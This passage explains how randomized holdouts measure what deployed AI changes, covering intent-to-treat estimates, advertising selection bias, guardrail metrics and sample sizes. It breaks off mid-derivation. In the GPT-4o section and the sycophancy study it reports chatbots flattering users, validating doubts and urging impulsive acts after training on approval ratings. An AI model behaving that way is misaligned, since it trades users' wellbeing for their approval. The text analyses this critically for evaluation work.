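# Randomized holdouts and incrementality tests for measuring what deployed AI changes

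## What a holdout measures and why usage data cannot replace it

A randomized holdout is an experiment in which a company or research team withholds an AI product, feature or model version from a randomly chosen group of people and compares their outcomes with everyone else's. The held-out group's outcomes are used to estimate what would have happened to the others without the AI. The difference between that and what happened with the AI is the incremental effect. Comparing users with non-users doesn't isolate this effect. Users of a coding assistant may finish more work than their colleagues, and users of a companion chatbot may be lonelier than their classmates, but those differences might have existed without the software. Medical researchers and economists call this kind of experiment a randomized controlled trial, and advertisers call it an incrementality test.

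Developers hold a great deal of data on their users, but usage logs cover only the people who use the product. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, compare studying AI's health effects this way to studying smoking with data from cigarette purchasers alone. Conversation logs are also commonly used to estimate how exposed each occupation is to AI, and *Who Uses AI?* (2026) found that weighting the logs to match the US workforce shrank those estimates by 42 to 93 percent. Weighting corrects only the mix of people, so even a perfectly representative log would not show how the same people fare without the product.

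Asking users how much the AI helps has a different weakness, because they have to guess how they would have done without it. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimate AI's benefits on simple tasks. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked Danish surveys on chatbot adoption to official labor records. Workers reported productivity benefits, yet two years after ChatGPT's launch the records ruled out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2%. Both findings can be true, because a worker may save time without earning more or working fewer hours, so the survey answers don't establish which outcomes changed.

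Benchmarks are an even less direct measure of what deployed AI changes than usage data. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes benchmarks, which score a model's outputs against a fixed set of test items, from trials, which randomize people's access to the AI and measure the effect on their behavior, performance or wellbeing. A model could answer nearly every medical question correctly and still change nothing for patients who never ask it, or who would have called a doctor anyway.

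### Potential outcomes and random assignment

Statisticians make the question precise by giving each person two potential outcomes: Y(1), the outcome with the AI, and Y(0), the outcome without it. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody ever observes both, so any estimate has to borrow the missing one from other people, and everything depends on whom it borrows from. Suppose an analyst borrows from non-users. The gap between users and non-users then has two parts:

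average gap = (average effect on users) + (average Y(0) of users − average Y(0) of non-users)

The second part is selection bias, the difference that would have existed between the two groups if neither had used the AI. We can't separate it from the effect using the raw gap alone.

Random assignment removes selection bias. When a random number determines who gets the AI, rather than a user, manager or algorithm, the people without it (the control group) have on average the same Y(0), the outcome without the AI, as the people with it (the treatment group). The control group's outcome can therefore be used to estimate what the treatment group's outcome would have been without the AI. Chance differences between the groups remain, so a trial reports a confidence interval with its estimate. The method used to calculate a 95% confidence interval would produce a range containing the true effect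 in 95% of repeated experiments.

A holdout also relies on the assumption that one person's treatment does not change another person's outcome. If a worker with an AI assistant writes better briefing notes and a colleague in the control group uses them, the colleague's work improves too, and the trial understates the effect. Parikh and colleagues describe a less visible form of interference, in which one person's use of an AI system changes what an algorithm shows their peers. Where interference is likely, researchers can randomize whole regions, firms or classrooms.

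### From assignment to use

Random assignment determines who is offered the AI, but people then choose whether to use it. Some people in the treatment group ignore the product, and some in the control group get it elsewhere or use a competing one. A trial can therefore measure two different effects, that of being offered the AI and that of using it.

The intent-to-treat effect (ITT) is the average outcome of everyone assigned to treatment minus the average outcome of everyone assigned to control, regardless of what they then did. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains that keeping non-adopters in the comparison preserves the randomization and reflects real conditions but dilutes the measured effect. An employer deciding whether to buy licenses for a whole department wants this diluted estimate.

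The complier effect, which economists call the local average treatment effect or LATE, is the effect on people whose use of the AI the assignment actually changed:

complier effect = ITT ÷ (share using the AI in the treatment group − share using it in the control group)

Suppose 90% of the treatment group and 40% of the control group use an AI assistant, and the treatment group scores 2 points higher on a test. The ITT is 2 points. The difference in use is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so the complier effect is 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 points. We divide because assignment changed nothing for the 40% of people who would use the assistant in either group or the 10% who would use it in neither. The other 50% must account for the whole 2-point difference, so their average effect must be 4 points. The uncertainty also doubles, so an interval of 0.5 to 3.5 points around the ITT becomes roughly 1 to 7 points around the complier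 effect.

The 4 points apply only to that half. The trial gives no estimate for the 40% who got access to an AI despite the holdout, and they may well be the keenest users.

The division also requires assumptions that the ITT does not. Assignment must affect the outcome only by changing use (the exclusion restriction). If the treatment group also received a training day that raised everyone's score by half a point, only 1.5 of the 2 points came from using the AI. The true complier effect is then 3, but the formula still returns 4. There must also be no "defiers", people who would use the AI if assigned to control and refuse it if assigned to treatment. With defiers, the gap in use no longer equals the share of people whose use depends on assignment. Finally, assignment must change use by a fair amount. With 90% use in one group and 85% in the other, the divisor is 0.05, so the formula multiplies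 any error in the ITT by twenty.

The estimated complier effect also depends on how "use" is defined. Trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software, randomized licenses among workers at large firms. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), over 90% of workers with access used Copilot at least once, so by that definition the ITT and the complier effect are nearly equal. But many of those workers did not use it regularly, and some control workers obtained licenses anyway. In *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an average of 38% of the workers randomly assigned a license used it in a given week. If we ignore use in the control group, a hypothetical ITT of one hour saved per week becomes 1.1 hours when divided by 0.90 and 2.6 hours when divided by 0.38. The larger figure is correct only if occasional use had no effect. Otherwise, the division attributes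 occasional users' gains to regular users.

### What advertisers learned about selection

Economists studied this problem before advertisers did. In 1986 Robert LaLonde compared standard statistical estimates of a job-training program's effect with the results of a randomized experiment, and many of the estimates did not match. Advertising has since provided far larger tests. Advertisers can easily compare purchases by people who saw an ad with purchases by people who did not, and for years the industry treated the difference as the ad's effect. The president of comScore, a large data provider, described the method in 2008: "We determine who has viewed the ad, then compare online purchases." *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, by Lewis, Rao and Reiley, gives the example of somebody who searches for "ebay shoes". That person will probably buy shoes on eBay whether or not eBay pays for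 an ad above the results.

*A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) describes several sources of selection in who sees an ad on a platform such as Facebook. People have to be online to see an ad, and people who are online more also buy more online. The delivery system learns which users are likely to buy and shows them the ad more often. Advertisers also bid most for likely buyers in the auction for each ad slot, which adds to the selection.

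The bias matters more when the effect is small. In an example that Lewis and colleagues calibrate to retail experiments at Yahoo!, customers spend $7 on average over two weeks, with a standard deviation of $75, and a successful campaign adds 35 cents. Seeing the ad explains about 0.0000054 of the variance in spending. Even a hidden difference between viewers and non-viewers that explained only 0.0001 of the variance would outweigh the effect.

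Facebook's experiments allowed a direct test of whether an analyst with enough data could correct for the selection. Facebook's Conversion Lift tool randomly divides an advertiser's target audience into a test group, whose members may see the campaign, and a control group, whose members never do. The researchers took the true effect from the experiment, then discarded the control group and tried to recover the same number from the test group alone by comparing people who saw the ad with similar people who did not.

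Gordon and colleagues did this for 15 campaigns covering 500 million user observations. One of them, a retailer's two-week campaign, had 25.5 million users. Purchase rates were 0.045% in the test group and 0.033% in the control group (rescaled to hide the retailer's real figures), so the ITT was 0.012 percentage points. Only 37% of the test group saw an ad, and no control user did, so the effect on those who saw it was 0.012 ÷ 0.37, or about 0.033 points. That is a 73% lift over the rate at which those same people would have bought without the ad, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 103%. Simply comparing viewers with non-viewers gave a lift of 316%.

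For that campaign, some of the adjusted estimates were close to the experimental result. For another, the experiment found a lift of 2.4%, and the nearest adjusted estimate was 1,306%. For a third, also with a lift of 2.4%, nearly all the methods produced negative estimates. In half of the studies that tracked purchases, the estimates were consistently off by more than a factor of three. The usual diagnostic did not reveal these errors, because viewers and non-viewers looked alike on the recorded characteristics after matching, so an analyst could not have identified the accurate estimates without the experiment.

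The fifteen campaigns were a small, hand-picked sample, and the analysts did not have all of Facebook's data. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) addressed much of this objection in a follow-up, *Close Enough?*. They used 663 experiments chosen to represent large US tests on the platform, and over 5,000 features for each user, including Facebook's own predictions of who would respond to the ad. They tried two methods. Matching compares people who saw the ad with people who did not but had a similar estimated probability of seeing it. Double machine learning trains one model to predict who sees the ad and another to predict who buys, then uses both to correct the comparison. The table shows the median lifts, which also appear in the published version of *Close Enough?*.

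| Outcome | Randomized experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stage (e.g. viewing a page) | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle stage (e.g. adding to a cart) | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late stage (e.g. purchase) | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Estimates from double machine learning differed from the experimental result by more than chance would explain in about 75% of 1,673 comparisons. Both methods usually improved on the plain comparison of viewers with non-viewers, but not enough to be useful as measurements.

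The researchers attribute the errors more to the data than to the models. Who sees an ad depends on the state of each auction, which platforms typically do not record. One caveat is that all the campaigns came from advertisers who had chosen to experiment. Another is that all three authors had ties to Facebook. Two worked there part-time to get access to the data, and the third is an employee who owns stock in its parent company, Meta. Neither the selection of campaigns nor these ties seems likely to have produced errors of this size.

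A more serious objection is that a wrong number may still lead to the right decision. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) gives this some support. It found that a crude industry metric, which credits a sale to the last ad a person clicked, would lead a manager to a different decision about a campaign than the experiment would 12 to 20% of the time. The paper's own method lowered that to 8 to 12%. It trains a model on 2,226 past experiments and predicts the result for campaigns that never had one. The model explained 88% of the variation in effect per dollar, against 19% for the last-click metric. This is the strongest case so far for relying on rich data, but the method depends on randomized trials. With only 50 experiments, the model explained 37%. An AI developer with a handful of holdouts would be closer to that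 figure, if the approach carried over at all.

### Whether the lesson carries over to AI assistants

Like people who see an ad, people who use an AI assistant heavily are not a random sample. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2025), a survey of 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, found that ChatGPT users earned slightly more than non-users with similar experience even before ChatGPT existed. An analyst who compared the two groups' pay would attribute part of that earlier gap to ChatGPT. Employers also influence who uses these tools. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* reports that most firms kept their highest-priority workers out of the trials because participants had only a 50% chance of getting a license. Those firms presumably chose to give these workers licenses, so a comparison of license holders with other staff outside the trial would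 include them.

This bias can also make AI look worse than it is. Among participants in *The efficiency-gain illusion* who used AI for some tasks and not others, more used it for the difficult versions than for the easy ones. Comparing tasks done with AI to tasks done without it would then compare harder tasks with easier ones and make the AI look slow. Parikh and colleagues raise the same concern about measuring harm. Adolescents prone to depression may seek out chatbots for support, in which case heavy users would be more depressed even if the chatbot had no effect or helped.

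The analogy with advertising would fail under some conditions, which are worth checking case by case. An ad's effect is tiny compared with the ordinary variation in spending, but if an assistant halves the time a task takes, a modest selection bias will distort the estimate without reversing it. Selection also matters less for outcomes that rarely occur without the product. In the 15 Facebook campaigns, the adjusted estimates were more accurate for visits to a particular landing page, which few people reach without the ad, than for purchases. The developer may also know why each person encountered the AI. When software decides by a fixed rule where to display an AI summary, the developer can log every input to that rule, a record the ad platforms lacked. This isn't possible when people choose to open a chatbot, because they have reasons that logs don't record.

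The closest test in software comes from Microsoft. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) studied an unidentified Windows feature that the company switched on for a random set of devices, while other users could turn it on themselves. About 4.5% of the second group did, and they were heavier users of their computers. This was an easier problem than Facebook's because there was no auction or targeting algorithm. Careful adjustment recovered the experimental result for a general measure of device performance, but not for the outcome the feature was meant to change. The best estimates showed a 54% reduction, compared with 43% in the experiment. Even the unadjusted comparison had the right direction for both outcomes, which may be all a developer needs to decide whether to keep a feature with a large effect. But the estimated reduction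 was a quarter too large, even though it comfortably passed a standard robustness check for whether a plausible hidden factor could have produced the whole effect.

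## Choosing the treatment, the comparison and the outcomes

A trial estimates the effect of one treatment relative to one alternative, so "the effect of AI" could mean many different numbers. Suppose people answer 50% of a set of medical questions correctly with no help, 60% with a search engine, 66% with last year's version of a chatbot and 67% with the new version. The new version's effect is 17 percentage points compared with no help, 7 compared with search and 1 compared with the old version. A hospital deciding whether to send patients to the chatbot instead of a search engine needs the 7-point estimate, while a developer deciding whether to replace the old version needs the 1-point estimate.

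The table gives a decision that each combination could inform. For a feature or a safeguard, "previous version" means the same product without it.

| Treatment | Compared with no AI | Compared with a rival's AI | Compared with the previous version | Compared with ordinary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI | Should a school allow AI at all? | (No rival exists) | Should an employer revise a policy based on trials of older AI? | Should a library teach students to use AI or search engines? |
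| One product | Should a firm buy licenses for staff who have no AI? | Which product should the firm buy? | Should the firm pay for the upgrade? | Should a health service recommend this chatbot to patients who now search the web? |
| One feature | Should a developer sell the feature as a separate product? | Should a customer switch products to get it? | Should the developer launch it? | Should a search engine show AI summaries above its results? |
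| A new model version | Could the model give novices a dangerous skill? | Would its release add to the danger from models already available? | Should the developer replace the current model? | Does the model need stronger safeguards than a search engine? |
| A safeguard | Is the product, with the safeguard, fit to offer to teenagers? | Should a regulator require it of every developer? | Should the developer keep it? | Should the developer block answers that people can find by searching? |

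People in a control group without AI do something else instead, so "no AI" is an incomplete description of the comparison. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running trials of AI assistance. One pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before Copilot, so a trial of Copilot measures what it adds to autocomplete. The researchers suggested naming the tool or way of working that the AI displaces, and choosing a comparison that fits the decision the trial is meant to inform.

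The choice of comparison can determine whether the AI appears to help. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave medical scenarios to 1,298 UK adults. They randomly assigned some to use one of three chatbots and the rest to use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Participants with a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher. If the researchers had barred the control group from looking anything up, the same chatbots might have looked useful. The study used older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the gap between the groups may have changed since.

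Tests of dangerous capabilities raise a similar problem. To learn whether a model would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, researchers often compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet. But search engines now include AI-written answers, so the control group may be using AI too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, cites Anthropic's solution of allowing the control group "2023 level online resources". That comparison estimates what AI has added since 2023. A comparison with today's internet estimates what the model adds to the help an attacker can already get, which is more relevant to whether releasing that one model is dangerous. However, a series of models could each add little and still add a great deal in total, which one researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called a "boiling frog" problem.

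### A running example: adding memory to a chat service

Consider a fictional chat service with 100 million weekly users. The company is about to add a memory feature, which will store facts from a user's conversations and draw on them in later ones. "Is memory good for users?" is too vague to test. A testable version specifies six things:

| Part of the question | Memory test |
|---|---|
| Population | Adults who used the service in the month before the test |
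| Treatment | Memory on by default, with a setting to turn it off |
| Comparison | The same service and model without memory |
| Outcomes | *Benefit:* the share of users who say the service helped them finish what they came to do. *Harms:* the share whose questionnaire answers indicate emotional dependence on the chatbot; hours a week spent with friends and family; a close friend or relative's rating of their relationship with the user; emergency mental health visits, from health records |
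| Period | 12 weeks |
| Decision rule | Launch only if the 95% confidence interval for the benefit lies entirely above zero and the interval for each harm excludes a harm as large as a limit set in advance |

The test has to run long enough for memories to accumulate, because the feature has no stored memories on the first day. Some users will turn memory off, but some would also do so after a launch, so the company needs the intent-to-treat effect, which is the effect of offering memory whether or not people keep it on. Some people in the control group may also use another company's chatbot that has memory, so the test may not compare people who have memory with people who have none.

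*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* provides a template for reporting the result. With invented numbers, it might read: "Among adult users of the service, assignment to memory caused an estimated increase of 1.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 1.9) in the share who finished what they came to do, compared with the same service without memory, over 12 weeks." The template ends by stating where the finding may not apply, which here would include teenagers and people who have never used a chatbot. A claim about AI that doesn't fit this form probably goes further than the trial can support.

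The decision rule matters because a trial with several outcomes often gives mixed results. If memory helps people finish tasks but also makes them more dependent, a team that wants to launch can argue afterward that the benefit matters more. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how the music service Spotify makes decisions from A/B tests, which are randomized comparisons of two versions of a product. Spotify sorts outcomes into success metrics, which a change should improve, and guardrail metrics, which it must not worsen by more than a set amount. A change meant to increase music listening might have podcast listening as a guardrail, in case people switch from podcasts to music. Spotify also checks whether any metric has deteriorated and whether the experiment ran properly, for instance whether the groups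 are the sizes that random assignment should have produced.

Some companies instead combine all the outcomes into one weighted score. That makes the decision simple, but it means a large enough gain in finished tasks could offset any amount of dependence, which guardrails would prevent.

### Which outcomes to measure

The easiest outcomes to measure are those the company already logs, such as messages sent, thumbs-up ratings and days on which a user returns. Changes in these outcomes are often hard to interpret. People may return more often because the chatbot remembers their project, or because they have come to depend on it. They may send fewer messages because they have lost interest, or because they no longer have to repeat themselves.

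Users' approval can rise while a more important outcome gets worse. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports a live-chat experiment on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its user. Sycophancy raised participants' ratings of response quality by 0.38 points and their stated likelihood of returning by 0.51 points. It also made them more convinced that they were in the right in a conflict with another person, and lowered their willingness to repair that conflict by 0.51 points. The measures of returning and repairing were stated intentions, and people may act differently. But a company that measured only ratings and return visits would have preferred the sycophantic version.

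The other person in that conflict may not use the chatbot, so the company's logs could miss any harm to them. The memory test therefore includes a rating from a friend or relative. Users should choose that person before random assignment, because the chatbot's memory could otherwise influence whom they pick.

Logs also stop when a user leaves. If memory drives away people who find it intrusive, the remaining users in the treatment group will look more satisfied than the full group would have. Researchers can still survey the people who left or, with their consent, find them in health records. Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish labor records likewise covered workers whether or not they used a chatbot. Outside records can take months to arrive, and many serious harms develop slowly, so long-running tests often need quicker proxy outcomes.

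Researchers should name the benefits and harms they will measure before they see any results. If memory had no effect on any of 20 outcomes, about one would still show a statistically significant difference by chance at the usual 5% threshold. An analyst who chooses outcomes afterward can present that one as a benefit, or report only the measures of harm with reassuring results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends specifying categories of harm in advance, such as loss of skill, over-reliance and psychological effects. Researchers should measure these harms the same way in both groups and report all of them, including those without a significant difference. A higher dropout rate in the treatment group than in the control group may itself be a sign of harm.

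Asking how the feature could go wrong helps in drawing up the list. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions that memory has made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it does so broadly. That is reason enough for the company running the fictional chat service to measure dependence and relationships. The list will still miss harms nobody thought of, so the company should also hold open-ended interviews with some users in both groups.

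### Why "no significant harm" is not "no harm"

Spotify's *Lesson 1*, part of a course on guardrail metrics, distinguishes two ways to test for harm. An inferiority test checks for evidence that the outcome got worse. A non-inferiority test checks for evidence that it did not get worse by more than a chosen amount, called the non-inferiority margin. The product passes the second test only if the test rules out harms of that size or larger.

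Let δ be the treatment group's average minus the control group's, on an outcome where higher is better, and let M be the margin. An inferiority test starts by assuming that δ ≥ 0, so the product passes unless the data show harm. A non-inferiority test starts by assuming that δ ≤ −M, so the product passes only if the data show that any harm is smaller than M. As Stitch Fix's *Suffering from a Non-inferiority Complex?* (2019) explains, the analyst checks whether the whole confidence interval for δ lies above −M. For an outcome where higher is worse, such as dependence, the whole interval must lie below M.

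Suppose the chat service sets a margin of 0.5 percentage points for the share of users who are emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The table shows four possible results.

| Estimated increase in dependence, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Statistically significant harm? | Passes the non-inferiority test? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (−0.6 to 1.4) | No | No |
| 0.0 (−0.2 to 0.2) | No | Yes |
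| 0.2 (0.1 to 0.3) | Yes | Yes |
| 0.9 (0.7 to 1.1) | Yes | No |

The test in the first row was too small to tell whether there was harm. Its interval includes an increase of 1.4 points, which would be 1.4 million more dependent people among 100 million users, yet the company could truthfully announce that it found no significant harm. Inferiority tests give companies an incentive to test fewer people, because smaller tests are less likely to find a significant harm.

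In the third row, memory causes harm, but less than the company decided in advance to tolerate, so the result is only as defensible as the margin. Stitch Fix cites guidance from clinical research that the margin should be the smallest difference that would matter in practice. Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?* warns that inexperienced teams tend to set margins so tight that they block good features or so loose that they miss real harm. At this scale half a point is 500,000 people, and the company should have to explain why the benefit would justify nearly that many additional cases. Setting the margin at zero doesn't avoid the question, because the company would then have to show that memory reduces dependence, and a harmless feature would nearly always fail that test.

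Increases within the margin also add up across launches. If the company launches five features and each increases dependence by 0.4 points over the version before, all five can pass even though dependence has risen by 2 points. To detect this, the company needs to compare the current version with an older one, or with a group that received none of the five features.

Schultzberg and colleagues show that guardrails with non-inferiority tests don't need a stricter significance threshold when a company uses several of them. Researchers who test many outcomes for benefits usually do need one, because every extra test is another chance of a false success. But a product must pass every guardrail, so adding one can't make it easier to launch a harmful product. Each added guardrail does make a harmless product harder to launch. If a harmless product has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent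 guardrails, its chance of passing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The company then needs a larger test, and may be tempted to drop guardrails instead.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, days after launching it based on favorable A/B tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the decision to launch it in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article for which the newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had created many candidate versions and used intelligence and safety evaluations to narrow them to a handful, which OpenAI then tested on some of its users. Four employees told the newspaper that users preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return every day.

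OpenAI says its small A/B tests tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side responses, and patterns of use. Most of its evaluations without users also looked good, but none of those it ran before launches specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Either way, the company gave the positive test results more weight than a subjective objection.

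OpenAI began the rollout on April 24 and completed it the next day. Users immediately complained about absurd flattery. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". The company later acknowledged more serious problems, including validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, April 27, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI concluded that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" to reveal the problem.

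Neither account suggests that the random assignment failed, and HH probably did make people return more often. Testing it on ten times as many users would have measured that effect more precisely and made the case for launching even stronger. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes a sound estimate for a badly chosen outcome as "a credible answer to the wrong question".

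OpenAI had also weakened its A/B tests by adding a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were among the outcomes the tests measured. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well when approval is the measure of success, whether or not it has become more useful. Developers should therefore judge a model on at least some outcomes that they did not train it to improve. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction would help if users tire of flattery, but it wouldn't detect harm to people who remain satisfied, or to the people around them.

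The choice of comparison mattered too. OpenAI restored a version from late March, called GG internally. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included GG. Even with a good measure of sycophancy, testing HH against GG would have shown only how much worse the problem had become since March.

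### Measuring people or scoring the model

Developers can also check a new model for harmful behavior before anyone uses it, by having another AI play the user. For *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) compiled 809 metrics, each describing a behavior that experts or earlier benchmarks classify as good or bad for users, such as encouraging healthy relationships or flattering excessively. For each metric, one model wrote scenarios involving teenagers and adults, a second played the user for up to six turns, often pressing for a bad response, and a third judged whether the behavior occurred.

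Across 48,540 conversations, the ten models tested showed the desirable behavior in 68.7% of the relevant cases and avoided the harmful one in 53.1%. They avoided inviting the user to keep talking or come back only 1.7% of the time. A trial that counted return visits as a success could reward such invitations.

OpenAI could have used a benchmark of this kind to identify the problems with HH without exposing anyone to it. Researchers can also put every model through the same simulated suicidal crisis or delusion, which they could not ethically create for real people. But the benchmark has no control group and does not measure human outcomes. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues state that a model can pass a metric on supporting users' agency without this showing that users become more autonomous. The failure rates also don't show how often these behaviors occur in ordinary use, because the simulated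 users were designed to provoke them. Outside experts judged the example conversations an adequate test of the metric in only 20 of 33 assessments. They were unsure in ten and judged them inadequate in three. The researchers also tested models through developers' programming interfaces, without the memory and other components of a finished product, so the chat service can't use their results to determine what its new feature would do.

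Simulated users may also behave unlike real ones. When Bean and colleagues gave three chatbots the full medical scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5%. The participants often left out symptoms, and some ignored correct suggestions. When the researchers replaced the participants with AI models, the simulated users did better than the real ones, and their results correlated only weakly with those of the human trial. For the chat service, simulated conversations are an easy way to find worrying behaviors and decide which harms the trial should measure. Estimating how much memory changes those harms still requires giving memory to some people and withholding it from others.

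## How many people a test needs

Once the chat service has chosen its outcomes, it must decide how many users will go without memory. The invented results for emotional dependence included one confidence interval from −0.6 to 1.4 percentage points and another from −0.2 to 0.2. If about 5% of users are dependent, the wide interval would require roughly 3,700 people in each group, and the narrow one about 91,000 in each. An interval five times narrower requires 25 times as many people because chance error shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

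Suppose the company assigns n users to each of two groups. Let σ be the standard deviation of the outcome, which describes how much individuals differ from one another, and let δ be the smallest true effect the company wants to be able to detect (the minimum detectable effect). Each group's average has a variance of σ²/n, and subtracting one average from the other adds the two variances. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the estimated effect, is therefore:

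standard error = √(σ²/n + σ²/n) = σ√(2/n)

An estimate is significant at the 5% level if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. With no true effect, that happens in 5% of tests. With a true effect of δ, the estimates from repeated tests scatter around δ, and 80% of them land above δ minus 0.84 standard errors. A test therefore has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding the effect, when δ equals 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Setting δ = 2.8σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives the working formula:

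n per group = 2 × 2.8² × σ²/δ² ≈ 16σ²/δ²

For a yes-or-no outcome, σ² = p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who have the outcome. If 60% of users finish what they came to do, σ² is 0.24, and detecting a change of 1 percentage point takes 16 × 0.24 ÷ 0.01² = 38,400 people per group. The formula also works for a non-inferiority test, with the margin in place of δ. If 5% of users are dependent and memory is harmless, the chat service needs about 30,400 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of half a percentage point.

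The 80% power is a convention, and a test with that power misses one in five effects of size δ. Raising the power to 95% changes the 16 in the formula to 26. A company with five independent guardrails needs about the same increase, because a harmless product has an 80% chance of passing all five only if it has a 96% chance of passing each. The formula also assumes that the company assigns people individually and that everyone in the treatment group encounters the AI. The test needs more people if the company randomizes whole regions or firms, or if many people in the treatment group never encounter the AI.

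### When the holdout is small and the treatment group is huge

A company that has already launched a feature will usually want to withhold it from as few people as possible. With n_h people in the holdout and n_t in the treatment group, the standard error is √(σ²/n_h + σ²/n_t). If the chat service holds out 1 million of its 100 million users, the second term adds only 1% to the variance. Leaving that term out removes the factor of 2 from the derivation:

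holdout size ≈ 8σ²/δ²

Detecting the half-point change in dependence would then take a holdout of about 15,200 people. Adding people to the treatment group would barely improve the estimate, but doubling the holdout would cut the standard error by 29%. Before a launch, when a company gives a new feature to a small group and everyone else serves as the control, precision depends instead on the size of the treatment group.

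The saving is available only when the company measures the outcome for nearly everyone in the larger group, which it can do with logs but not with questionnaires. If 20,000 people in each group answer the questions about dependence, the test compares 20,000 people with 20,000, even if millions have the feature.

### Why advertisers need millions of people

Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analyzed 25 randomized online advertising experiments by large US retailers and financial firms. Most of the experiments reached millions of customers, but most were still too small to measure returns precisely. The standard deviation of spending was commonly ten times the average, because most people buy nothing in a given two-week period and a few spend a lot. The median confidence interval for a campaign's return on investment was more than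 100 percentage points wide.

The typical retail campaign described earlier had an effect of 35 cents per person, against a standard deviation of $75. By the working formula, detecting that effect takes 16 × 75² ÷ 0.35², or about 735,000 people per group. A test of that size can show that the ad had an effect, but is too small to show whether it was profitable. The campaign cost 14 cents per person and the retailer kept half of each sale as gross profit, so it needed 28 cents of extra sales per person to break even. Telling a 35-cent effect from a 28-cent one means detecting a difference of 7 cents, which is a fifth as large and takes 25 times as many people, about 18 million per group.

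Ten of the 25 advertising experiments in a draft of *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) were large enough to show reliably whether the ads had any effect. Only three could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. None could do so for a 10% return, and the most powerful would have had to be seven times larger to do it. Lewis and Rao calculated that an informative experiment typically needs more than ten million person-weeks, where a person-week is one person observed for one week.

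A test that is too small can also mislead when its result is significant. With 100,000 people per group, the standard error in the retail example is about 34 cents, so an estimate has to reach 66 cents to be significant, while the true effect is 35 cents. Any significant positive result would therefore be almost twice the true effect or more. If a company published only its significant results, every effect it published from such tests would be exaggerated.

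### AI effects that are small per person and large in total

The required sample depends on an effect's size relative to the ordinary differences between people. Detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, which is plausible when an assistant greatly speeds up a task, requires only 16 ÷ 0.5² = 64 people per group. A small workplace trial can detect an effect that large, but it cannot rule out one a hundred times smaller, which could still be important if a hundred million people experienced it.

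Suppose memory causes the average user to spend one minute less a week with friends and family. Across 100 million users, that comes to about 1.7 million hours every week. If the standard deviation of time with friends and family is 8 hours, or 480 minutes, detecting the change takes 16 × 480², or about 3.7 million people per group. The company has that many users, but it would have to persuade everyone in the test to report how they spend their time. With 10,000 respondents per group, the minimum detectable effect is about 19 minutes a week, or 32 million hours across all users.

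The chat service has an easier problem than an advertiser, which has to distinguish a profitable effect from a slightly less profitable one. The service may care only about harms above a certain size. But the company should state its margin both per person and as a total, because a reduction that looks negligible for one person may not be when added up across all users.

Lewis and Rao expected experimentation to favor the largest firms, since only they have enough customers to learn much from it. The same is likely true of AI. An outside researcher with a few thousand volunteers can find large effects, but the developer may be the only one with enough users to detect an effect of a minute a week.

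### Rare harms

For a rare event, 1 − p is nearly 1, so σ² is approximately p. A relative change of r in an event with base rate p is an absolute change of r × p. Putting both into the working formula gives:

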